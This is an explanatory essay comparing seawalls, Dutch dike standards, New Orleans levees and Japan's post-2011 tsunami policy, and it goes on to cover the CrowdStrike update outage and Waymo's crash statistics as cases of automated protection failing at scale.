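Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, compared 2011 death rates across 133 municipalities. Mortality was strongly related to the height of the tsunami, the strength of social ties (roughly measured by the crime rate) and support for the Liberal Democratic Party, Japan's long-ruling party. An earlier draft, quoted in The Japan Times' *Community bonds, not seawalls, key to minimizing deaths* (2014), "found no support" for the claim that walls had saved lives. But a municipality can contain dozens of neighbourhoods with very different walls, and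 averaging over them could hide a local effect.

In *Substitute or Complement?*, Ye and Aldrich (2019) studied more than 550 flooded neighbourhoods averaging about 1,360 residents. They measured social ties by counting cultural centres, public facilities such as libraries and gyms, and non-profit organisations. Stronger ties were associated with lower mortality only among people over 65, and the benefit was greatest in poorer, less educated neighbourhoods. The explanation is that neighbours and volunteer firefighters went into homes to warn frail people and carried some of them out on their backs.

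Using the same neighbourhood data, Aldrich (2023), in *How social infrastructure saves lives*, did find that each extra metre of wall was associated with a lower death rate among the over-65s. The rate averaged 4.7%, and it was 0.23 percentage points lower per metre of wall, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.46 points. Each extra metre of tsunami was associated with a rate 0.36 points higher, so the decrease per metre of wall was roughly two-thirds of the increase per metre of tsunami.

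Aldrich mainly argues that libraries, parks and community centres would save more lives than seawalls for the same money. He estimated that an extra metre of wall, costing $5m, might save 40 elderly people, and that one community facility, costing $1m, might save 26.

The costs and benefits don't seem to cover the same number of people. A fall of 0.23 percentage points would save 40 lives only if there were about 17,000 elderly people. Even if a third of residents were elderly, the population would be over 50,000. His estimate for facilities assumes one extra site per 1,000 residents, so that population would need more than 50 sites instead of one.

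The statistical evidence for facilities is also no stronger than the evidence for walls. When Aldrich matched similar neighbourhoods, those with more facilities had death rates 1.1 points lower, but the standard error was 0.77, so the difference could easily be chance. A higher density of non-profit organisations, his other measure of social ties, was associated with higher mortality. Social ties probably helped some old people escape, but the data don't show that spending money on libraries saves more lives than spending the same amount on walls.

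### Why the answers differ

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result for walls |
|---|---|---|
| Nateghi and colleagues | Homes destroyed and deaths, as shares of the whole municipality | Worst at about 5 m, better above |
| Obringer and Nateghi | The same rates, modelled together | Perhaps not a key predictor |
| Troncoso Parady and colleagues | How quickly survivors left | Prompt departure 30% less likely |
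| Aldrich and Sawada | Deaths, as a share of people in the flooded area | No protection found |
| Aldrich | Deaths among people over 65, by neighbourhood | 0.23 points lower per metre |

The studies disagree partly because they use different denominators for the death rate. Aldrich and Sawada divided deaths by the number of people living in the flooded area. Nateghi and colleagues divided by the population of the whole municipality, because the older records don't include the number of people living in the flooded area.

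Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and a wall reduces the number flooded from 4,000 to 2,000. If 5% of the people flooded die either way, deaths fall from 200 to 100. The death rate for the whole town halves, from 2% to 1%, but the rate among people flooded stays at 5%. The rate among people flooded therefore does not reflect the lives that a wall saves by keeping land dry. It can also fail to reflect deaths that a wall causes by drawing more people onto low ground, because those people also increase the number flooded.

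Results also depend on the choice of outcome. A wall that weakens the water protects houses directly, but many of the people in them will have left before the water arrives. Later departures don't by themselves show that more people died, because lower water can make up for the delay, as with the Kamaishi breakwater.

The treatment of wall height explains another part of the disagreement. Aldrich's regression fits a straight line, which gives every metre the same effect, so it couldn't have shown a peak at 5 m even if there was one.

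The studies are consistent with tall walls reducing damage, low walls having little effect or doing some harm, and people near walls leaving later. The effect on total deaths is the least certain, though tall walls seem more likely to have modestly reduced deaths than increased them. None of the studies separates a wall's effect on the water from its effect on the behaviour of the people behind it.

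### Fudai

Fudai, a village of about 3,000 people north of Tarō, is the best-known example in favour of high defences. Its long-serving mayor, Kōtoku Wamura, who had lived through the 1933 tsunami, insisted on a 15.5 m floodgate near the river mouth because local accounts put the 1896 wave at 15 m. Critics thought the gate extravagant. It was completed in 1984.

The 2011 tsunami was higher than the gate, but the water that came over stopped short of the village's homes. The wave wrecked the harbour outside, and one villager who had gone to check on his boat went missing. In Ōtsuchi, further south, a wave of about 15 m went over a 9 m wall, according to a Smithsonian account quoted in *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*.

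Fudai's valley is narrow, so a gate about 200 m long could close it, whereas Tarō's wall was more than 2.4 km long. Few towns could have got 15.5 m of protection from so short a barrier. Wamura, unlike Tarō's builders, also planned for the worst wave anyone remembered. But water still came over the gate, and a somewhat larger tsunami might reach the houses. After 2011, Fudai's residents have better reason than most to trust their barrier, which could make them slower to leave next time.

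### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's defence against tsunamis depended mostly on an estimate of how high the waves would be. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had cut down a coastal bluff to put the first four reactors on ground 10 m above sea level. In the 1960s it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 m, based on the 1960 wave from Chile. It raised the figure to 5.7 m in 2002 and later to 6.1 m. The waves that struck on 11 March 2011 were about 13 m high.

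The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the plant. Most of the generators and switchboards were in basements, so the backups failed together. A few generators higher up survived, but two of them couldn't deliver power because the water had ruined their switchboards. Cooling failed and the fuel in three reactors melted. Two other reactors stood on ground 13 m high, where one air-cooled generator kept running and powered both.

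An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. According to the government's investigation committee, TEPCO calculated a wave of up to 15.7 m in 2008, after government seismologists had judged that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Executives regarded the figure as hypothetical and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

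A wall might not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, partly because a seawall designed for the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The ruling concerned a wall, but TEPCO could also have fitted watertight doors or put a generator and its switchboard on higher ground. Neither measure required it to predict the exact height and direction of the wave.

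## How the Netherlands, New Orleans and Japan set their standards after disaster

Fukushima Daiichi's defences depended on TEPCO's estimate of the highest wave that would reach the plant. After a disastrous flood in 1953, Dutch mathematicians instead assumed that a higher flood was always possible and calculated how much protection was worth paying for. The Netherlands now tries to make floods behind its main defences extremely rare. New Orleans after 2005 and Japan after 2011 settled for barriers that the sea will overtop more often, so safety there depends more on whether the barriers hold when overtopped and whether people evacuate in time.

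### The flood of 1953

On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm broke the dikes (levees) of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died, and the economic loss was 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent a repeat. In October the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam began working out how high the dikes should be, and it had a provisional answer by December. Van Dantzig (1956) explains the method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

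Until a few decades before the 1953 flood, Dutch engineers built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record there. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder counted how often high tides at Hook of Holland had passed each height over fifty years. On a logarithmic scale the counts fell almost on a straight line, so the chance of the sea exceeding a given height halved with every extra 21 cm. After the flood, the Mathematical Centre looked separately at storms that had followed a particular path and found a figure of 25 cm. The difference matters for high dikes, because another metre cuts the yearly chance of the sea exceeding the dike by a factor of 27 at the first figure but only 16 at the second. The records showed no sign of an upper limit to the sea's height, so even a very high dike had some chance of failing.

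### The optimal height of a dike

Suppose a dike protects land where a flood would cost V, and the chance of such a flood is now p0 a year. Each added metre costs k. Adding X metres lowers the yearly chance to p0 × e^(−αX), where α measures how fast the risk falls with height. The expected annual loss is that chance multiplied by V.

The loss recurs every year, whereas the government pays for the dike once. To compare the two, Van Dantzig treated the losses as an insurance problem. A fund that earns interest at rate δ can pay an expected loss of €1m every year for ever if it starts with €1m divided by δ. The total cost to minimise is therefore

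kX + p0 × e^(−αX) × V / δ

Each extra metre costs the same, but it prevents less loss than the one before. The total is lowest at the height where a little more dike would cost exactly as much as the loss it prevents:

k = α × p0 × e^(−αX) × V / δ

Since p0 × e^(−αX) is the chance of failure after the work, the best chance of failure is

p = δk / (αV)

Take V = €10bn, k = €50m, δ = 3% and α = 3.29 per metre, so every 21 cm of added height halves the risk. The optimal chance of failure is 0.03 × €50m divided by 3.29 × €10bn, or about 1 in 22,000 a year. The starting chance p0 affects only the height needed to reach this target. A dike that now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year needs another 0.94 m, which costs €47m.

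If the property behind the dike doubles in value, the target halves, and reaching it takes 0.21 m more height, which costs about €10.5m.

| Loss if the dike fails | Best yearly chance of failure | Extra height | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10bn | 1 in 22,000 | – | €0.46m |
| €20bn | 1 in 44,000 | 0.21 m | €0.46m |
| €50bn | 1 in 110,000 | 0.49 m | €0.46m |

The last column doesn't change because the expected annual loss at the best height is δk/α, which doesn't include V. A country that follows this rule as it grows richer will have rarer but more damaging floods. A large disaster behind a dike therefore doesn't by itself show that it was a mistake to build the dike, or to build behind it.

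The rule works only if somebody keeps raising the dike. If the value of the property behind it doubles and its height stays the same, the expected annual loss doubles to €0.91m, much as losses grew in the hypothetical town where people built behind an unchanged levee. The fund needed to cover future losses rises from €15.2m to €30.4m. Spending €10.5m on extra height would reduce the fund needed by €15.2m, a net gain of €4.7m. If bringing in contractors and buying land costs more than €4.7m before any height is added, it is cheaper to wait for more growth and then add more height at once.

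### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula assumes that a flood happens only when the sea passes a certain level. Van Dantzig defined a dike's height as the water level at which it might break, which can be below its top, but using that definition requires knowing the level. The Corps did not know it for the canal walls in New Orleans. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a teaching page on the method, notes that it considers only overtopping. If weak soil gives a dike a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, cutting the annual chance of overtopping from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 44,000 barely reduces the chance of a flood.

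The simple version also holds V constant, but Van Dantzig expected Dutch wealth to grow by 1.5 to 2.5% a year. A government that builds only once should allow for that growth in advance by subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate. With 3% interest and 2% growth, the optimal chance of failure falls to a third, about 1 in 66,000. Van Dantzig found it odd that the safety of later generations should depend so much on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment.

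He also estimated that dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 0.7 m a century, and he planned to restore the lost height periodically. Each round of work would therefore return the chance of flooding to the same level. Eijgenraam showed in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the best policy in a growing economy is instead to keep the expected annual loss within a steady range, which means lowering the chance of flooding as the potential damage grows. With the values above, 2% growth alone requires raising dikes by about 0.6 m a century, or 1.3 m including the sinking.

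Deaths are harder to include. One option was to double V, which on the 1953 figures would value each life lost at about a million guilders, although Van Dantzig's paper prints 100,000. He thought even the smaller sum was far too high for a general norm. But any sum he considered acceptable would have added hardly any height to the dikes, since a 10% increase in V adds only 3 cm. He suggested multiplying V by a single factor to cover lives, disruption and shock, and wanted the responsible authorities to choose it because he saw no scientific way to do so.

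The formula also treats a €20bn flood as twice as bad as a €10bn one. Van Dantzig expected the harm to jump once a flood passed some unknown size and the country no longer had the resources to reclaim its land. He doubted that averages were a suitable guide to a few very large risks, and he used them mainly to keep the analysis simple. Accepting a worst case twice as bad in return for halving its probability makes sense only if the country can recover from it.

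Finally, the formula leaves out the levee effect, because it assumes V grows at the same rate however high the dike is. It still gives the right height for the property that ends up behind the dike, but it can't be used to judge whether that property should be there.

Because the constants were uncertain, Van Dantzig chose the most unfavourable plausible values. For the dikes he studied, which might break at a water level of 4.25 m, this gave a safe level of 6.73 m, and he regarded about 6 m as reasonable. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Delta Commission's cost–benefit analysis put the optimal chance of flooding for Central Holland at 1 in 125,000 a year. The commission instead advised building for a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year. It considered the analysis very uncertain, and it assumed that dikes would have some strength left above that level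 and that a flood would not destroy everything.

### The current Dutch standards

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended standards at least ten times stricter, to make up for the growth in population and wealth since 1953. The work would have cost an estimated €11.5bn. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues then used cost–benefit analysis to work out what each area needed, as they describe in *Economically efficient standards to protect the Netherlands against flooding*. Parliament put new standards into the Water Act with effect from 1 January 2017, and they moved into the Environment Act in 2024.

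The older rules set a water level that each dike had to withstand. The new ones limit the chance of flooding, a government official explained to Dutch Water Sector, so even a high dike can fail the test if its soil is weak. According to ENW, the Dutch network of flood-protection experts, the limits apply to 234 segments of dike, dune and dam, averaging 15 km long. A long segment has to be stronger per kilometre than a short one with the same limit, because it has more places to break. A flood counts if it causes deaths or substantial damage, which in practice means water averaging at least 20 cm deep across a neighbourhood.

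Two calculations determine each limit. The first gives everyone behind a main defence the same basic protection, a chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year:

individual risk = chance of flooding × share of people present who die × share who have not evacuated

In a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes), a breach fills the land quickly and may kill 10% of the people there. If nobody leaves beforehand, the standard allows the dike to fail at most once in 10,000 years. If 90% leave, the limit is once in 1,000 years. In large, deep polders, where a breach would kill about 1% of those present, the limits are once in 1,000 years and once in 100 years. The planners always include a scenario in which the flood is a surprise and nobody leaves, and they assume relatively few people can evacuate from the crowded coast.

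The second calculation is a version of Van Dantzig's. It values a death at €6.7m and adds €12,500 for every other person affected, with a 5.5% discount rate and 1.9% economic growth. The stricter of the two limits becomes the standard, and for about a third of the segments that is the limit for basic protection. The planners also checked the chance of a single flood with very many deaths, because the limits from both calculations could still allow one. ENW puts the current chance of a flood with 1,000 or more casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year.

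The limits on ENW's map run from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in a million. Each segment also has a stricter alert value, so that engineers can start work before the dike falls below its legal minimum. The economic limits and alert values differ by a factor of 2.8 on average, according to a background report by the Dutch government (2016). The government still adjusts individual segments, most recently through a decree in Staatscourant (2025), the official gazette, effective January 2026.

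Most of the main defences don't yet meet these standards. The government's Delta Programme aims for all of them to comply by 2050, which may mean work on about 2,000 km of dikes. Since 2014 engineers have upgraded or declared safe 219 km. Projects for another 887 km are due between 2025 and 2036, which would require more than three times the average pace so far. About 80% of the 9 million people behind the main defences already had the basic level of protection in 2020, and the programme expects 82% to have it by 2029.

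Dutch policy also includes land-use planning and evacuation, but ENW says that making floods less likely is almost always the cheapest way to reduce risk in the Netherlands. However, it suggests that limiting the growth of potential damage could be wise in the long run.

### New Orleans after 2005

The United States rebuilt the defences of New Orleans to withstand a 100-year surge, a standard taken from federal flood insurance, which uses the 100-year flood as its threshold. The 1965 project had aimed to withstand a storm with a return period of 200 to 300 years, although engineers estimated the two figures by different methods. The old system was also unfinished, and it failed under conditions less severe than it was designed for.

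Grist's *20 Years After Katrina, New Orleans' Levees Are Sinking* puts the cost of the new system at $14.4bn. The Army Corps of Engineers rebuilt or expanded almost 200 miles of levees and closed the shipping channel that had funnelled the surge towards the city. It also built a two-mile barrier at Lake Borgne, east of the city, which can stop a surge of up to 26 feet. Gates and large pumping stations at the mouths of the three outfall canals now keep water from Lake Pontchartrain out of them. The Corps armoured the landward side of levees and floodwalls so that water running over the top is less likely to wash them away, a protection the 2005 levees lacked.

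Van Dantzig's method can be used to estimate roughly what a stricter standard would be worth. If a flood above the design standard caused the $21bn of damage to buildings the Corps estimated for 2005, halving its chance from 1% to 0.5% a year would save an average of $105m a year. At 3% interest, that is worth $3.5bn today, about a quarter of what the whole system cost. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an armoured levee that stays up lets in much less water than a broken one. Still, the 1% standard is hard to defend on economic grounds unless the extra height would cost billions.

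Hurricane Ida came ashore south-west of New Orleans as a Category 4 storm on 29 August 2021, sixteen years to the day after Katrina. The new system kept the surge out of the city, but the storm flooded communities outside the system and cut the city's electricity. The worst surge struck further south, so the levees succeeded without being tested to their limits.

The levees are also sinking. Grist reports that the sea around the city is rising about half an inch a year and that some sections of the system are settling almost 2 inches a year, faster than the Corps projected. At those rates, a section loses a foot of height relative to the sea in about five years. The Lake Borgne barrier may lose a few feet of protection by mid-century. A surge like Hurricane Michael's in 2018, which reached almost 20 feet, could then come close to the top of the barrier. Andy Horowitz, a historian who wrote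 a book about Katrina, told Grist that several Gulf storms since 2005 had far exceeded the system's design and that only luck had kept them away from New Orleans.

Raising the levees again takes steady funding. On the west bank of the Mississippi alone, the Corps's programme would cost an estimated $1.8bn over 50 years and include 49 miles of levee raising, with the federal government paying 65%. Biz New Orleans' *West Bank Flood Authority Advances Levee Upgrades* (2026) describes a project at Bayou Segnette that raises the lowest point in the west bank system from 12 to 15.5 feet. The work includes I-walls, the type that slid in 2005, but that alone doesn't show whether the new ones are weak.

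In August 2025 the Corps said federal cuts had left it without money for its annual levee inspections in Louisiana, which cost about $1m. The money was back within a week, according to WBRZ's *Federal funding for Louisiana levee inspections secured* (2025), and local levee districts had continued their daily checks. Grist reports wider cuts to federal projects that would have made the region more resilient. Sandy Rosenthal, whose campaign group drew attention to the Corps's design errors after Katrina, called the system good but said she was concerned for the first time since its completion.

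Responsibility is less scattered than in 2005, when no public body oversaw the whole line. Two regional authorities now operate the system, one on each bank of the river. The eastern one has 192 miles of levees and floodwalls (Biz New Orleans, *FPA-East Names Director of Operations*, 2026) and 244 floodgates on land. If each gate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying open in a storm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one open gate would be 22%. The real chance is probably much lower because crews have days of warning to find and fix a stuck gate, but that depends on having enough trained people.

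In August 2026 the western authority also took over the levees around Lafitte, under a new state law. Two months earlier, federal and state officials had agreed on 19 actions to speed up coastal projects, according to EIN Presswire's *Louisiana, U.S. Army Corps of Engineers announce agreement to fast-track Louisiana infrastructure* (2026). One action would let the state carry out protective work on more than 10,000 individual homes and other structures. The parishes on the list are all outside New Orleans.

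### Japan's two levels of tsunami

After 2011 the Japanese government divided tsunamis into two levels. MLIT, Japan's land ministry, describes Level 1 tsunamis as those that occur once every several decades to a hundred-odd years. Seawalls are meant to stop these and protect lives, property and the coastline. Level 2 covers the largest tsunamis, which occur roughly once every several hundred to a thousand years. According to PIARC's *Disaster Management Manual*, the government's priority for these is to save lives, mainly through evacuation.

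To set the height of a wall, planners look at marks left by past tsunamis on that stretch of coast and simulate the earthquakes they consider likely. They choose a design wave from the Level 1 group, then adjust the wall for cost, upkeep and the environment. On much of the coast the walls are well below the height of the 2011 tsunami, as the ministry's diagrams show.

Tsunami heights vary by many metres from one event to the next, so stopping a Level 2 wave would take a far larger wall. A very high wall with steep sides would be unstable, so the new walls slope more gradually, and each metre of height adds 4 m to the width of the base. Matanle and colleagues calculate that a 10 m wall with a flat top 3 m wide is 43 m across at the bottom. At the same slopes, a 14.7 m wall would be almost 62 m across and contain about twice as much material. Van Dantzig had warned that, for the same reason,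 it is unrealistic to assume a constant cost per metre over a large range of heights. Many of the towns are also small, and his formula gives a lower wall where there is less property to protect.

For Level 2, a 2011 law lets governors designate three kinds of zone.

- In yellow zones people could die or be injured. Towns there must publish hazard maps, choose refuges and plan evacuation drills.
- Orange zones are more dangerous, and new hospitals and welfare homes there must have rooms above the expected water level.
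- In red zones, which local ordinances define, people could not escape quickly enough, and houses must also have a floor or roof above the water.

Towns can also add walls and gates to road embankments inland to limit how far the water spreads.

### Walls that can be overtopped

The ministry wants Level 1 walls that don't break easily when a larger tsunami goes over them. Engineers have to guard against the scouring that brought down many walls in New Orleans and Tōhoku. Water can scour the base of a wall as it falls over the top or drains back to sea, and if the wall collapses, later waves enter through the gap.

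The new design protects the landward slope and foot of the wall against this scouring, and a canal behind the wall collects some of the water that flows over it. Matanle and colleagues describe Fudai's floodgate, which the 2011 tsunami overtopped without breaking, as the model. Isobe, in *2011 Great East Japan Earthquake Tsunami and Future Tsunami Disaster Mitigation*, argues that coastal structures reduced the depth of flooding in 2011 even when the tsunami partly destroyed them, which agrees with the simulations of the broken Kamaishi breakwater. A wall that stays standing should reduce flooding more. But no tsunami far above the design height has struck one of the new walls, so the evidence for them comes from older structures, models and calculation.

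A wall that stays up gives people more time, but if a tsunami overtops it by several metres, the water behind it could still be deep enough to kill.

### The new walls and the towns behind them

In 2012 the government began building 440 seawalls with a combined length of 394.2 km. Hiroshige (2014) put the cost at about one trillion yen. If both figures cover the same walls, that is about ¥2.5bn per kilometre. Residents in some places called for a review of the plans. The dispute mattered beyond Tōhoku because officials expected to copy the approach on coasts further south that are exposed to a Nankai Trough earthquake.

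At Tarō the new port wall is 14.7 m high, and builders raised the surviving original wall to between 10 and 12 m. The new wall is still about a metre below the official height of the 2011 tsunami and 2.6 m below the mark on the fishing cooperative's tower. The city has moved many homes to new districts cut into the forested hills. It has kept the lowest land for parks, sports pitches, a solar farm, shops and the fishing industry, with no housing. Another housing area, only slightly higher than the port, is on ground raised by up to 3 m, and some of its buildings have evacuation roofs.

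Moving the homes uphill protects Tarō much more in a Level 2 tsunami than the wall does, because it takes people off the land that would flood. It also weakens the case for such a high wall. Matanle and colleagues ask whether a shrinking town whose homes are moving uphill needs it. The new works also block the view of the sea from nearly everywhere on the low ground, where people will still work in the daytime. Satoshi Itō, the hotel owner, had blamed the same problem for slow evacuation in 2011.

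The walls should last 80 to 100 years, but many of the towns may be much smaller by then. Matanle and colleagues searched 181 reconstruction plans and related documents for references to sea-level rise. They found only one, which concerned the scenery and ecology of a bay rather than the height of the walls. Four officials at the Reconstruction Agency told them that the government had left it out because the sea was rising very slowly. The agency may be right about the first few decades, but towards the end of a wall's life, a metre of sea-level rise could allow some Level 1 tsunamis to go over the top.

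### Recent warnings

Evacuation has to work every time, even when the wave turns out to be small. On 20 April 2026 an earthquake of preliminary magnitude 7.5 struck off Sanriku. Japan's meteorological agency warned of waves of up to 3 m, and Iwate Prefecture advised people in 11 towns to evacuate, according to the Associated Press's *Powerful 7.5-magnitude earthquake strikes off Japan, tsunami alert issued* (2026). The port of Kuji, in northern Iwate, recorded a wave of 80 cm.

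The first forecast for Iwate on 11 March 2011 was also 3 m. Forecasts of 3 m have therefore preceded both a wave of about 16 m at Tarō and one that would not have reached the foot of many walls. Leaving each time gives people practice, but those who learn from the small waves that the warnings exaggerate will be slower to leave before a large one.

On 8 June 2026 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake off the southern Philippines led the agency to issue advisories from Ibaraki Prefecture to Okinawa. Vedomosti's *Из-за угрозы цунами в Японии эвакуируют 42 000 человек* (2026) reported that Japan was evacuating 42,000 people. Early measurements showed waves of around 20 cm or less, according to Xinhua's *Tsunami waves observed in Japan after powerful quake off Philippines*. Usually fewer people leave than are advised to, and only the number who leave would show whether people are keeping the habit of evacuating.

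### When the sea exceeds the standard

| | Design standard | The barrier in a larger event | The people behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Chance of flooding from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million a year | May hold, with some strength to spare | Some evacuate; few can from the crowded coast |
| New Orleans | 100-year surge | Armour should keep overtopped levees standing | Most evacuate, with days of warning |
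| Japan's Tōhoku coast | Level 1 tsunami, about once in 50 to 150 years | Wide base and protected slopes should keep the wall standing | Evacuate within minutes; many homes now uphill |

Over 80 years, a surge at least as large as the 100-year surge has a 55% chance of striking, compared with 0.8% for an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. People in New Orleans and the Tōhoku towns should therefore expect to see their standards exceeded within about a lifetime, while most Dutch people behind a dike segment with a strict standard never will.

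By the Dutch formula for individual risk, the average risk of death from flooding in New Orleans is roughly 1.1 in 100,000 a year, about the same as the Dutch limit. This assumes a 1% yearly chance of flooding, the 1% death rate among people exposed in 2005, and an evacuation like Katrina's, when roughly eight in nine people left. The estimate may be too high, because water running over intact levees should kill fewer people than the breaches did, or too low if the levees keep sinking. For someone who has no way to leave, the same formula gives a risk of 10 in 100,000, ten times the Dutch limit. Buses and shelters for those people would probably save more lives for the money than higher levees.

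The 2011 tsunami killed about 3.5% of all residents of the flooded area on the Tōhoku coast, whether or not they fled. If a tsunami of that size comes once in 300 to 1,000 years, the average risk of death was about 4 to 12 in 100,000 a year. Tarō had waves of that size only 115 years apart, and a 4% death rate at that interval gives a risk of about 35 in 100,000 a year. Moving homes uphill reduces the risk most, because people who live and sleep above the water no longer have to evacuate within half an hour.

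Evacuation can bring an area with a low flood-protection standard close to the Dutch limit on deaths, but it saves no buildings. A $21bn flood with a 1% yearly chance causes an average of $210m in damage a year, however many people leave beforehand. The Dutch approach protects both people and buildings, provided the government keeps raising the dikes as the land sinks and the property behind them grows. It also leaves people with almost no experience of floods, and if a dike segment with a strict standard fails near the coast, many of them will still be at home.

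## Automated protection that failed on many machines at once: CrowdStrike and Waymo

Levee builders have to raise each mile of bank separately, but a software company can improve the same program on millions of computers, or in every car it runs, in an afternoon. A fault it misses can spread just as fast. On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road across the city.

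### What CrowdStrike's software does

CrowdStrike started in 2011 and sells a security product called Falcon, mostly to organisations. Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer. The sensor watches what other programs do and blocks those that behave like an attack.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and the user can restart it, but a serious error in kernel code makes Windows stop the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept that risk. From the kernel, a security program can see new processes and file changes across the whole machine. It can load early enough during startup to catch malware that also loads then, and even an attacker with administrator rights finds it hard to switch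 off. Some tasks, such as inspecting heavy network traffic, may also run faster there.

### The update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. The first is a new version of the sensor, which contains program code and the machine-learning models that help it recognise attacks. The company tries each version on its own computers, then with early adopters, then offers it to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is a small configuration file that lists patterns of suspicious behaviour. Because attackers change their methods quickly, CrowdStrike sent these files to everyone at once, and customers couldn't delay them.

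Falcon uses machine learning, but the fault that crashed the computers was in a configuration file, not a model. Engineers write the patterns in these files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers.

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The definition of these patterns had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
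2. In tests, engineers put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to look up the missing value.
3. CrowdStrike released four patterns of this type in March and April, and they all worked, because none of them used the 21st field either.
4. On 19 July it released two more, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The automatic checker approved it, because the checker also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
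5. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Nothing in the code prevented this, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike trusted the July file partly because the earlier ones had worked. People in Tarō had similarly trusted their seawall after four small tsunamis.

### Crashes, repairs and losses

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Windows computers that were off or offline during that time were not affected, nor were Macs and Linux machines. Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because the file was on their disks and the sensor loaded again each time they started.

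Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that percentage suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Gatwick Airport, for example, warned passengers of delays.

The fix was simple, but staff had to apply it by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, compared with the week before the update, and about 99% by 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages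 include sensors that never crashed. If a third of all sensors had crashed, 97% online would mean that only about 91% of the crashed ones were back.

Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the US by revenue) other than Microsoft lost $5.4bn directly in the CrowdStrike outage. Smaller firms, public bodies and companies in other countries also lost money, so the total must have been higher.

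Whether Falcon has reduced total harm depends on how many break-ins it has stopped since 2011. At a hypothetical $5m for each serious break-in, $5.4bn equals 1,080 of them. Falcon may well have stopped more than that, but prevented break-ins are hard to count, and a rival product might have stopped many of the same ones. Nobody has shown that total harm rose or fell. The outage was extremely expensive, and Doan and Day (2024) reported it under the headline *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, but nearly all the computers were working again within ten days.

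The outage also differs from a flood in that the defence itself did the damage, at a time when nobody was attacking those 8.5 million computers. When a levee breaks, the damage comes from the water it was holding back.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every field with a real value instead of a wildcard. The most general remedy was to release each new configuration file in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with engineers checking for crashes before each expansion. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

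If the July file had gone first to 1% of the computers that crashed, and engineers had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a file meant to catch a new kind of attack now reaches most customers later, and if the attack is already spreading, some of them will be hit while they wait. For most files, a wait of a few hours seems worthwhile to avoid another July 2024, but the company needs a faster route for emergencies, and a faulty file could go out that way too.

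A staged release catches only faults that are triggered during the stages. The February version of the sensor already contained the mismatch, but its staged release didn't reveal it because no pattern used the 21st field yet. A staged release would probably have caught the July file at the first stage, because the file crashed a computer the next time the sensor checked a message between programs.

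Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer ways of releasing updates (Microsoft, 2024). Its programme for antivirus companies now works with them to define and follow such practices. Microsoft also recommends keeping only a small part of security software in the kernel, to collect data and block attacks, and moving the rest outside, including the part that reads update files. The July fault was in that part, so with this design it would have stopped one program instead of the whole computer.

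This resembles armouring a levee against overtopping, because the computer keeps working, though perhaps without protection until the security program restarts. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but that significant work remains before a robust product could work without a kernel component. David Weston, who leads operating-system security at Microsoft, told CRN in 2025 that making the competing vendors successful was in Microsoft's interest.

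### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
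|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

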